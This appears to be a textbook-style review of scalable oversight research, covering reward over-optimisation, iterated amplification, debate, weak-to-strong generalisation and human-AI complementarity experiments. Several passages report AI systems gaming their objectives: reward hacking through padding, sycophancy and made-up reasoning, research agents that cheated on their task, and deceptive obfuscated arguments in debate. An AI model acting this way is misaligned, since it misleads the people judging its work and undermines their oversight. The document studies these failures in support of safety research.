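Training against a single reward function can also go wrong when people have different preferences and nobody is mistaken. If 60 per cent of people like brief answers and 40 per cent like detailed ones, the trained policy will write brief answers almost every time. Collecting more labels would not fix this, because it would only make the estimate of the 60 per cent more precise. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists representing many different people with one reward function among the method's fundamental problems.

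The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues against treating every disagreement as random noise. It suggests using several preference models, reporting uncertainty and setting explicit constraints where they suit the task better. For matters of taste, one way to use several models is to fit a reward model to each user, as PerSPL does. This would be a poor way to reduce flattery, because a model fitted to users who like to hear that they are right would reward the chatbot for telling them so.

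Some disagreements between raters have a right answer, and the majority may get it wrong. If three raters out of ten notice that a program deletes the user's files, the other seven have missed a problem, not expressed a different taste. A majority vote discards the three most valuable labels, and a reward model trained on all ten learns that the program is probably fine. The raters' choices alone don't show whether a split like this comes from taste, chance or expertise, but their reasons can.

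### Are these failures still found in newer models?

Training against a learned reward can lead to over-optimisation, where further training lowers the expert's scores. In Ye and Benton's 2026 experiments, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 both over-optimised within a few hundred training steps when models of their own strength graded them using the expert's instructions. The point at which the expert's scores began to fall varied a lot between runs, so a developer can't find it in one run and reuse it in others. In one run, the expert's score dropped sharply when Qwen's stories became extremely long and started switching between languages.

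Over-optimisation may also explain why later rounds of rubric writing helped so little. Once Qwen had trained against one grader, new instructions generally failed to restore the grader's original agreement with the expert. The stories left to grade had already passed the first grader's checks, so their faults were probably harder for the same model to detect.

The problem also occurs when optimizing a model's instructions instead of its weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a 2026 experiment by Wahi in which an automatic search revised the instructions given to a model that looks for defects. One revision raised the score for how well the model's reasons matched the expected ones from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by imitating their wording, but the model became no more precise at identifying defects. In a separate incident, corrupted labels led the search to delete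 correct rules.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes padding, sycophantic agreement and made-up reasoning as tactics that a policy combines, which suggests that correcting for only one will leave the others in place.

The evidence that training teaches models to mislead people is older. Wen and colleagues used small models that were dated by 2026, so their error rates are a poor guide to current systems. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes for people to miss, but it can also argue better for the ones it makes, and people can't check a long passage any more thoroughly in three minutes than they could in 2024.

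## How could AI assistance help people judge work too hard for them alone?

A person with three minutes to check an answer against a long passage would do much better if someone pointed to the sentence that the answer misquotes. An AI system can search the passage in seconds, and several proposals for amplification use such systems to assist the rater.

### Is checking easier than producing?

The proposals share the premise that, for many tasks, people can evaluate a result more easily than they can produce it. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) make this assumption in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* and draw support for it from complexity theory. Finding a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start can take known algorithms exponential time, but anyone can check a proposed route by following it.

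Finding a mathematical proof may take years, but if its steps are shown, a checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. An AI assistant can make checking easier still by pointing out mistakes. If it reports that step 63 divides by zero, the checker can confirm this by reading one line.

Leike and colleagues assume that judging an answer is easier than producing one. They acknowledge that this fails for yes-or-no questions, because judging a bare "yes" is as hard as answering the question, but they argue that it holds again once the person also asks for an explanation.

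An explanation helps less with a long-range policy forecast. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) discusses the choice between two designs for a public transit system, where data on long-term results takes ten years to arrive. A forecaster can explain the reasoning behind a choice, but many of the steps are also forecasts, such as how many people will travel and what repairs will cost. The checker therefore has to redo much of the forecaster's work. Assistants can still make the judgement better informed by looking up current passenger numbers or pointing out a forgotten expense, but they can't supply the missing data on long-term results.

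### Pointing out flaws

The simplest kind of help is a critique. The policy writes an answer, another model lists possible flaws in it, and the rater checks each one before giving a label. The rater can also train the critic by rewarding it for flaws that turn out to be real. If three raters out of ten notice that a program deletes the user's files, a critique can show the other seven what they missed.

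A rater learns a lot from a confirmed flaw, but if the critic lists no flaws, the answer may be sound or the critic may have missed something. A critic may also report a flaw that doesn't exist, in terms too technical for the rater to dismiss. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, observe that a criticism can itself be flawed, so someone has to point out that flaw too, and so on.

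### Building up from easier questions

A critique is only useful if the critic understands the task. Iterated amplification, the method that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed, can begin with a model that knows nothing. It repeats four steps:

1. A person receives a question and breaks it into simpler subquestions.
2. Copies of the current model answer the subquestions.
3. The person combines those answers into an answer to the original question.
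4. Training teaches the model to give that final answer directly.

At first the model answers at random, so it can learn only what the person can answer unaided. Once it has learned to answer those questions, the person can use its answers to work out slightly harder ones, which the model learns next. If every question splits into five, ten levels of splitting lead to nearly ten million simple questions. Nobody has to go through them all, because at each level the model has already learned to answer the questions one level down. The person would still be a bottleneck, so another model learns to imitate how they choose subquestions and combine answers.

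Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested this on five artificial tasks. In one, the model had to find where an element ends up after the same shuffle of 64 elements is repeated up to 63 times. The question for 40 shuffles can be split into where the element is after 20, and where an element in that position goes after another 20. The model learned the tasks almost as fast as it did when trained on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers. But a program did the splitting, so the experiment didn't test whether people could split real problems.

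For the transit system, the person might ask separately about usefulness, cost and risks, then split cost into construction and maintenance, and finally ask what similar projects cost. Even an inefficient split is enough if it makes the final answer somewhat better than the model's own, because training can then pass the improvement on to the model. Public records can answer some of the simplest questions, but others, such as how many people will use the system, remain forecasts however finely the person divides them.

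Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, which builds up evaluation in a similar way. A person first trains an assistant on a task they can judge alone. The assistant then helps the person judge a harder task, and their joint judgements train the reward model for the next agent, which can become an assistant in turn.

Suppose the agent has to write a fantasy novel. Assistants could summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how each character develops. Most educated people could do these jobs, so they could also judge whether the assistants do them well. The person rating the novel then uses this information instead of reading the whole book.

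This works only if each assistant's task is simpler and narrower than the task it helps to judge, and if the assistants together cover everything that matters. If none of them checks whether the plot contradicts itself, training can produce a novel with good grammar, vivid characters and an incoherent plot. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose things to check and another look for omissions.

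### Judging a summary of a book you haven't read

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried this approach at OpenAI on book summarization, in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. Raters took over 12 hours on average to read a whole book, and more than another hour to write a summary. That is over 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks the researchers used instead.

A simple program split each book, usually a novel of around 100,000 words. A single model based on GPT-3 wrote the summaries at every level.

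| Level | What the rater reads | Tasks per book |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 600 tokens of the book | About 200 |
| 1 | 10 to 13 summaries from level 0 | About 20 |
| 2 | Up to 8 summaries from level 1 | About 3 |
| 3 | The summaries from level 2 | 1 |

At each level, raters compared two summaries of the same text for coverage, accuracy and coherence, and a reward model learned from their choices. Raters could also see summaries of earlier parts of the book. At level 0, they spent about two and a half minutes reading the passage and a minute and a half on each comparison. Above level 0, they never saw the book and were told to judge each summary only against the lower-level summaries it was based on.

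A mistake in a low-level summary looks like a fact to the rater at the next level. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the main character to dance by asking for her hand. The model was given too little of the chapter for this meaning to be clear, and it wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". A rater one level up has no reason to doubt the proposal, and might mark down a summary for leaving it out.

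Details also get lost. If each summary keeps an important detail 90 per cent of the time, the detail survives all four levels only 66 per cent of the time. Some kinds of information are even less likely to survive. A clue in a mystery may look unimportant until the last chapter, so the first summary drops it. Resentment between two characters may build through small remarks, none of which seems worth including on its own.

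The researchers tested the model on 40 popular books from 2020, which were not in its training data. Two raters read each book in full. They gave just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries a 6 out of 7 and just over 15 per cent a 5. Human summaries sometimes received these scores too, but on average they were much better than the model's, which often read like a list of events. Scores for whole books were also lower than scores at any single level, as you would expect if errors accumulate.

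Training on every level gave no better results than training only on the opening of each book at levels 0 and 1. Wu and colleagues couldn't fully explain this, but they found that raters agreed with one another less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. Poor summaries at a low level can therefore make the labels at higher levels less reliable, as well as making the higher-level summaries worse.

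Raters who could look things up in the book would catch some of these errors. The researchers liked this idea but didn't try it, partly because their model could read only 2,048 tokens at once. They kept the summaries from every level, so a person who doubts a statement in the final summary can trace it back to the original passage. This works well for an invented marriage proposal, but it can't reveal a missing clue, because there is no statement to trace.

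### Two models argue before a judge

Someone who traces a doubtful statement reads only one branch of the tree. Debate uses this idea to train models, and an opponent chooses the branch. Two models answer a question, then take turns making short statements to persuade a human judge, who decides which of them said the most useful true things. Each model gains when the other loses, so it benefits from exposing the other's mistakes.

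Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that express passport service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need a list of everything that matters about both places, because each debater picks the point most likely to change the judge's mind.

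A debate can settle a question that would take the judge too long to answer. Suppose Alice says that there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when there are really 78,498. Bob asks her for the counts in the lower and upper halves. They have to add up to 78,500, so at least one of them is wrong, and Bob picks that half to split next. After about 20 halvings they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

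Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this. With ideal debaters, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any question in PSPACE, a very large class that includes finding the best move in many board games. If the judge sees one answer and no rebuttal, it can settle only questions whose answers come with a proof that can be checked quickly. Their first experiment was small and used an image classifier as the judge; tests with human judges came later. The classifier saw six pixels of a handwritten digit, and its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent when two agents competed to convince it.

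Debate relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say only experiments can show whether this holds for a given task. In the forecasting case, two debaters may disagree about travel habits in 2050 and end on a question no judge can answer. Debate would still expose arithmetic errors or misquoted statistics.

The proof also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, because Bob has to know the correct count for every range. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents rules under which an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. For a large program, that would mean documenting how and why every part works.

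### When nobody can find the flaw

Bob can also lose an honest debate because he knows that Alice is wrong but can't find where. For example, a quick test can show that a very large product of two primes isn't prime, but there is no known fast way to find its factors. Alice claims that such a number is prime. She divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor. One of these ten statements is false, but neither debater can tell which. If Bob guesses, he will probably choose a true statement, and Alice wins.

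This is an obfuscated argument, a serious problem for any method that splits questions. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) report in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that it arose unplanned in earlier experiments. In their solution, Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim until the last round, when a person judges the answer.

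Alice earns a reward only if she correctly says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the reward depends on how far off it is. In the example, Bob says that exactly one range contains a factor and that each range is equally likely to contain it. He therefore gives each of Alice's ten statements a 90 per cent chance of being true, but maintains that they can't all be true. Alice will probably pick a true statement, but Bob's estimate is then off by only 0.1. If she uses the same trick in the next round, it is off by about 0.01. Alice can't locate the error either, so she gains almost nothing from it.

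Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can always find good enough estimates, and that he needs not too much more computation than Alice if each claim is split into very few subclaims. Part of the computation grows like 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. That factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten.

An honest Alice now has a harder job, because Bob can cast a little doubt on every subclaim. She can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε, where ρ is fairly small.

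Suppose Alice claims that most studies of a drug show that it works, and 200 out of 300 do. Overturning the majority would take errors in 50 of the 200 favourable studies, or a quarter of them, so ρ is 4. Now suppose she presents a proof that needs all of its 100 steps. One step could be certain to be wrong even though each step has only a 1 per cent chance of being the wrong one, so ρ is 100. Proofs are therefore poorly suited to this kind of debate, even though they fit the premise about checking so well. The researchers suggest leaving mathematical claims to software that checks proofs, and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

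Stability also determines how much training the method needs. If every claim splits into five subclaims and a debate lasts six rounds, an opponent who picks branches at random will reach a single hidden flaw about once in 15,625 debates. With ρ = 2, a useful training signal should appear after about 64 debates, ignoring constants.

If Alice can't find a stable argument, the rules reject her claim even when it is true. This makes the method less useful, but she still gains nothing from a false argument. An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which broke the main theorem, and the July 2026 version fixes this. The guarantee concerns average rewards, so the judge can still be wrong in an individual debate. It also assumes that people judge the final questions correctly, and nobody has yet shown that language models trained by these rules behave as the theorem predicts.

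### When the assistant has the same blind spot

An assistant may share the faults of the policy it helps people judge, especially if both are copies of one model. Suppose both treat an unsafe dose of a drug as safe. A critic won't flag the error, and neither side in a debate will raise it. The rater may then trust the answer more than they would have without help, because the assistant found nothing wrong with it.

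If the policy has information about the flaw but hides it, however, a copy of the policy has the same information and can win a debate by revealing it. Competition therefore rewards disclosure, but only of information the models already have. To catch shared mistakes, Leike and colleagues suggest groups of different agents and assistants trained to look for errors. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of amplification in which the person and their assistants inspect the model itself during training, as well as its answers.

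Even a successful debate method would not be enough on its own to justify trusting an AI agent. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl and colleagues (2025) describe what a company would have to show before trusting an agent not to sabotage the company's research. The agent must have become good at debating, that skill must make it mostly honest, it must stay honest after training, and its work must tolerate some errors. They list open research problems behind these claims and don't say that any existing system meets these conditions.

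### Relying on the stronger model instead

Critiques, amplification and debate are all meant to improve the labels. An alternative is to train a strong model on flawed labels, in the hope that it will learn what the rater meant and not the rater's mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI using a small model in place of the human rater. They trained a much larger model on the small model's labels and compared it with the same large model trained on correct labels.

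They measured success by what share of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the correctly trained strong model was recovered.

Student models trained on labels from weaker supervisor models nearly always outperformed those supervisors. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between the supervisor's performance and the performance GPT-4 reaches when trained on correct labels. A likely reason is that a strong model already has most of the abilities the task requires, so the labels mainly serve to specify the task. Larger students also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did.

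The researchers then changed the training objective to favour the student's own confident predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. For the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the share recovered on language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent. On chess puzzles, training in stages helped, with each model supervising a slightly larger one.

Results were poor on the task that matters most for reward learning, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred. Students usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap, and the staged approach didn't help. They also began to copy the supervisor's mistakes before finishing one pass through the training data. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes from theory that the weak supervisor's quality limits the student, and that too much training makes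 the student fit the supervisor's errors.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why the experiment may be easier than the real problem. A future model will have been trained on a great deal of human writing, so it may imitate human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's mistakes. GPT-4's training data also included examples of people performing similar tasks, but no such examples will exist for tasks beyond human ability.

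### What automated researchers achieved in April 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had made rapid progress on this problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion in predicting which chatbot answer people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered at most 23 per cent of the gap. One of those methods combined the rival approaches by training the strong model to write critiques for the weak one.

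Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings in a forum. Their best method recovered 97 per cent of the gap. The work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. When the researchers didn't give each agent a different starting point, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, so they made much less progress.

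The researchers found most of the agents' ideas simple and intuitive, but described some as alien. They cite a method that kept only the half of the examples whose weak labels best fitted the strong model's internal representation of the data. It might, for instance, drop an answer labelled "bad" if the strong model represents it much like answers labelled "good". The method recovered 75 per cent of the gap.

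The best method also worked on other tasks, recovering 94 per cent of the gap in mathematics and 47 per cent in programming, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The second-best method recovered 75 per cent in mathematics but made programming results worse. The researchers tried only one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, and it improved results by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect the gain was small because they used a simple way of getting the model's own opinion.

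The agents also cheated. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak supervisor. In programming, one ran the code to find out whether it worked. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries.

A more basic limitation is that the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and have them scored against the correct labels. Students never trained on those labels, but the agents relied on them to find a good method. Nobody would have such labels for a task that people can't judge, so the agents would have to find a method on another task and then transfer it. The mixed results on programming and Claude Sonnet 4 show that a method may not transfer well.

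Later work used similar agents to train models against specific faults, such as deception and flattery. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that the agents' best methods significantly reduced the ten faults studied. The paper on this work, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), describes how Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 with only about 2,400 examples. The trained model's scores on those ten faults came close to the released model's. Public benchmarks can already measure such faults, so people had worked out how to judge them before the agents began.

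## Does AI assistance make human judgements more accurate?

Researchers can only measure a judge's accuracy on questions whose answers somebody already knows. This makes it hard to test methods meant for tasks that people can't judge. In 2021 the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this problem, now called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is better than most people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable results from the model, and experts check at the end whether they succeeded.

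Cotra's example is medical advice. A language model's training data contains far more medical research than any doctor has read, but also a lot of debunked research and uninformed posts. The participants have to get the model to give only sound advice, without consulting a doctor or a medical textbook. If a method works under these conditions, it may also work on tasks for which there are no experts.

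A fair test measures the accuracy of the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together. Suppose a person answers 60 per cent of questions correctly alone and 75 per cent with an AI's help. If the AI alone gets 80 per cent, the help has made the person more accurate, but they would have done better to copy the AI's answers. The pair shows complementarity if it is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. Assistance can still be useful without complementarity, because labels that are 75 per cent correct are better than labels that are 60 per cent correct, and a developer who doesn't trust the AI can't simply use its answers, whether directly or through a person who copies them without checking.

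### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI asked people to list everything wrong with short summaries, some of which contained a flaw that the writer had deliberately hidden. Raters who saw up to eight critiques by a language model found the hidden flaw 45 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for raters without help. They also listed about 50 per cent more flaws in total. The writers of the misleading summaries accepted 71 per cent of the assisted raters' critiques and 73 per cent of the unassisted raters', which suggests that the extra flaws weren't just noise. The experiment had no condition in which the model worked alone, so it can't show complementarity, where people and the model do better together than either does alone.

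Anthropic made all three measurements in 2022. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter assistant. One group answered exam questions on subjects from school to professional level. The other answered questions about a story of some 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, which was not enough time to read the story.

| Average accuracy | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
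|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| AI alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| AI alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with AI | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The human-AI pairs clearly beat both the people alone and the AI alone. However, each group had only five members, and the results exclude each group's best member, who had outperformed the AI without help. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which they wouldn't have in real use.

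*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the recorded conversations. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly, and they did best when they didn't ask the AI anything. The researchers suspect that people often answered the questions they knew themselves and accepted the AI's answers to the rest.

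A rough calculation shows how much this strategy could improve accuracy. Someone who knows 43 per cent of the answers and guesses the rest among four options will get 57 per cent right, the same as the participants did alone. If they instead take the AI's answer whenever they don't know, and it is right 57.2 per cent of the time, they will get 43 + 57 × 0.572, or 75.6 per cent. The pairs actually got 75.4 per cent. The close match may be luck, and the long conversations may have been about harder questions. Still, the pairs could have done this well without noticing any of the AI's mistakes, and their gain over the AI alone would disappear once the AI can correctly answer every question the person can.

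The story questions are better evidence that participants really checked, because participants couldn't know those answers beforehand and the message counts showed no such pattern. Participants reported asking the AI for a quotation and then looking it up in the story.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) studied code review at OpenAI. Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience took about 50 minutes to review each piece of code. An AI critic caught many more of the bugs planted by other contractors than these reviewers did. When contractors started from the critic's comments, they often deleted some but seldom added any. These teams caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer that didn't exist. People therefore contributed mainly by removing false alarms, which can make a rater mark down a correct program.

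*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the best result for debate with human judges. Two AI debaters read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judges could not see the story, but a program marked which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. People chose the right answer 60 per cent of the time without help, 78 per cent after questioning a single AI adviser, and 88 per cent after a debate. In separate tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made it less accurate.

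Two features of the experiment favoured debate. The single adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time, although a real system would usually argue for an answer it had reason to think was right. The judges also lacked the text, so debate could help just by showing them quotations. A language model that could read the stories got 92.5 per cent of such questions right, more than people did with a debate. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tested debate with AI judges on other tasks. When no text was hidden from the judge, debate had little or no advantage over having the judge answer directly.

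### Sending people the cases where the AI is unsure

The exam participants probably relied on the AI when they were unsure. In confidence routing, the AI instead judges the cases it is confident about, and people judge the rest.

Suppose an AI checks 1,000 sentences for factual errors. It has high confidence in 850 of its judgements, of which 782 (92 per cent) are right, and low confidence in the other 150, of which 90 (60 per cent) are right. Its overall accuracy is 87.2 per cent. People judging the same sentences get 697 of the 850 right (82 per cent) and 105 of the 150 (70 per cent), for an overall accuracy of 80.2 per cent. If people judge only the 150 and the AI's judgements are kept for the rest, 782 + 105 = 887 are right, or 88.7 per cent. This is more accurate than the AI alone, even though people are less accurate than the AI overall.

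The gain follows a simple formula:

gain = share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

The gain here is 0.15 × (0.70 − 0.60), or 1.5 percentage points. It depends on the AI being less accurate when it is less confident. If its confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, the 150 sentences would be a random sample, on which the AI would be right 87.2 per cent of the time and people 80.2 per cent. Sending them to people would then lower overall accuracy by about one percentage point.

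Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) report similar results in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini models had given to users, and careful raters established whether each sentence was accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its verdict was the most common judgement, and its confidence was the share of judgements that matched it.

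The AI fact-checker was right 87.7 per cent of the time. People recruited online, not selected for fact-checking skill, were right 75.1 per cent of the time individually and 80.6 per cent by majority vote. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or less, the AI was right only 60.5 per cent of the time, while the majority vote was right 71.3 per cent of the time. Giving those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. That figure is slightly inflated because the researchers chose the 62 per cent threshold for being among the best on the same data, but a range of other thresholds also gave higher accuracy than the AI alone.

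Routing also saves labour. People judged only 15 per cent of the sentences, and the result was much better than if they had judged them all.

### Showing evidence or showing a verdict

The same fact-checker can also help the people who judge the remaining sentences. It is less accurate than they are on those sentences, so its help could easily make their judgements less accurate. Jain and colleagues tested nine versions of this help, each with its own group of about 70 raters, and compared them with a group without help.

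Only the version that showed the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, significantly improved accuracy on the 280 sentences. When the AI's verdict was right, raters with this evidence were right 79.3 per cent of the time, compared with 71.3 per cent without help. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0 per cent of the time, compared with 61.5 per cent without help, a difference that could be due to chance. A quotation can be useful even if the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it.

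Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did better still when the AI was right, reaching 86 per cent accuracy. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters without help. This is over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's wrong judgement where the person would have been right without it. Overall, this help made no significant difference to accuracy. The AI was right on about 60 per cent of these sentences, so a fall of about 22 points on the other 40 per cent would cancel a gain of 15 points on the sentences it got right.

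The researchers also tried a one-round debate, in which raters saw two full analyses arguing for opposite verdicts. The debate neither helped raters when the AI was right nor hurt them when the AI was wrong, and they may have ignored the analyses.

In a further round, raters who were shown evidence judged the uncertain sentences, and routing reached 91.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 89.3 per cent with the original unassisted raters. Some of this gain may come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. Practice clearly mattered later, when unassisted raters individually got 82.7 per cent of all sentences right, up from 75.1 per cent. By then the evidence no longer helped raters, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate. Routing still worked, reaching 90.3 per cent with unassisted raters. Developers who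 test a form of assistance on new raters therefore have to test it again once those raters have gained experience.

Recchia and colleagues tested a different kind of help, in which the AI suggested what to look up. They gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the artificial language Lojban. For each question, participants saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching that answer online. Half the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

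The guidance didn't make participants more accurate. Those who had it were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for those without it and 75 per cent for GPT-4 alone. Some 1,700 hours of research therefore brought no improvement over copying GPT-4's answers. Specialists reviewed the guidance for the questions GPT-4 got wrong and judged only 39 per cent of it likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

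The research also made participants more confident in the AI's answer, even when that answer was wrong. The paper attributes this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Many participants took the absence of contradicting information as support. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

It is reasonable to be somewhat more confident in an answer after a search finds nothing wrong with it. If the answer has a 75 per cent chance of being right, and the search would expose one wrong answer in five, finding nothing raises the chance to 79 per cent. Confidence should rise much further only if the search would expose most errors, and a non-expert with 20 minutes to research a point of surgery usually can't be sure that it would.

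An earlier experiment by the same group had 192 people chat freely with the weaker GPT-3.5. They got 69 per cent of questions right, significantly less than the 75 per cent the model got alone. People who also saw its arguments for both answers got 73 per cent, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

### Why a broader test found almost no gain

People are fairly well suited to fact-checking, because anyone can read a web page. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested routing and assistance on 1,886 questions from nine collections, which covered specialist knowledge, factual search, long texts and detecting deception. More than 420 people took part, and the AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model.

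On the 952 questions used to compare the methods, the human majority's answer was right 49.9 per cent of the time and the AI's 68.9 per cent. The best form of routing reached 69.3 per cent, 0.4 points above the AI. That difference is about four questions, and the study was far too small to distinguish it from chance.

One reason is that the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9 per cent of the questions, so even perfect routing would have reached only 77.8 per cent. The AI's confidence also did little to identify those questions, because it was about as high on wrong answers as on right ones. On the deception tasks, it was no better than chance at separating the two.

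The contrast with fact-checking is clearest on the questions where the AI was least confident. On the sentences the AI was unsure about in Jain and colleagues' study, people beat it by 11 points. On 122 low-confidence questions in the newer study, the AI was right 37.7 per cent of the time and people 28.4 per cent. The AI's low confidence was a sign that a question was hard, but questions such as graduate-level physics problems were even harder for members of the public.

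Routing by comparing the AI's confidence with the person's did better on these questions. It beat both the AI and people when Xu and colleagues analysed each participant's answers separately, but not significantly when they used majority votes. Perfect routing would have reached 53.3 per cent, so this method missed most of the possible gain.

The study also tested two kinds of assistance on the low-confidence questions. One showed people the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. This raised their accuracy to 38.3 per cent, a lead over the AI equivalent to less than one question. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. They also tended to choose the first suggestion even when the second was right.

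The other kind had the AI split each question into about nine parts and ask people only about the parts it was unsure of. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long stories, but people answered only 0.5 per cent of the parts of those questions, so most of the gain probably came from the AI splitting the questions. Accuracy fell by 41.7 points on a set of graduate-level science questions. Each figure is based on a small number of questions.

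Splitting didn't help at all with deception, where the task was to decide whether an AI in a conversation was behaving suspiciously. If the conversation was about gardening, the model split the task into questions about gardening, and nobody had to judge whether the behaviour was suspicious. Yet people may have most to add on such tasks. In one collection of conversations with hidden motives, they did slightly better than the AI judge (83.3 against 81.7 per cent). They tended to notice social manipulation, while the AI judge noticed technical threats. A system that could distinguish these kinds of case might combine human and AI judgements well, even if the AI's confidence doesn't indicate when to rely on people.

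The participants were members of the public, and experts might have added much more on the specialist questions. But the result is consistent with a review that Recchia and colleagues cite, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI to begin with, but usually did worse than the AI when the AI was better. As AI systems improve, adding a person's judgement to every case will lower accuracy on more tasks, so it becomes more important to know which cases people should judge.

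### Debate with human judges since 2025

Debate should reduce over-reliance, because the judge always hears a case against each answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested this on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people already had firm opinions. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9 points, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3 points. With debate, people reached 70.1 per cent accuracy, and AI judges given the profiles and beliefs of particular people reached 78.5 per cent.

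*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study with 507 people. Each person chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technical subject, such as past US policy on supersonic aircraft. About half started with a false belief about the subject, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for both statements in three turns of up to 100 words each.

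Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent among people who judged a debate alone, and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent among people with a single adviser, who was wrong half of the time. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the debate group started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so it would have improved even if the debate had only made people choose at random. Each group also had only about 80 or 90 people, so a final gap of nine points could easily arise by chance.

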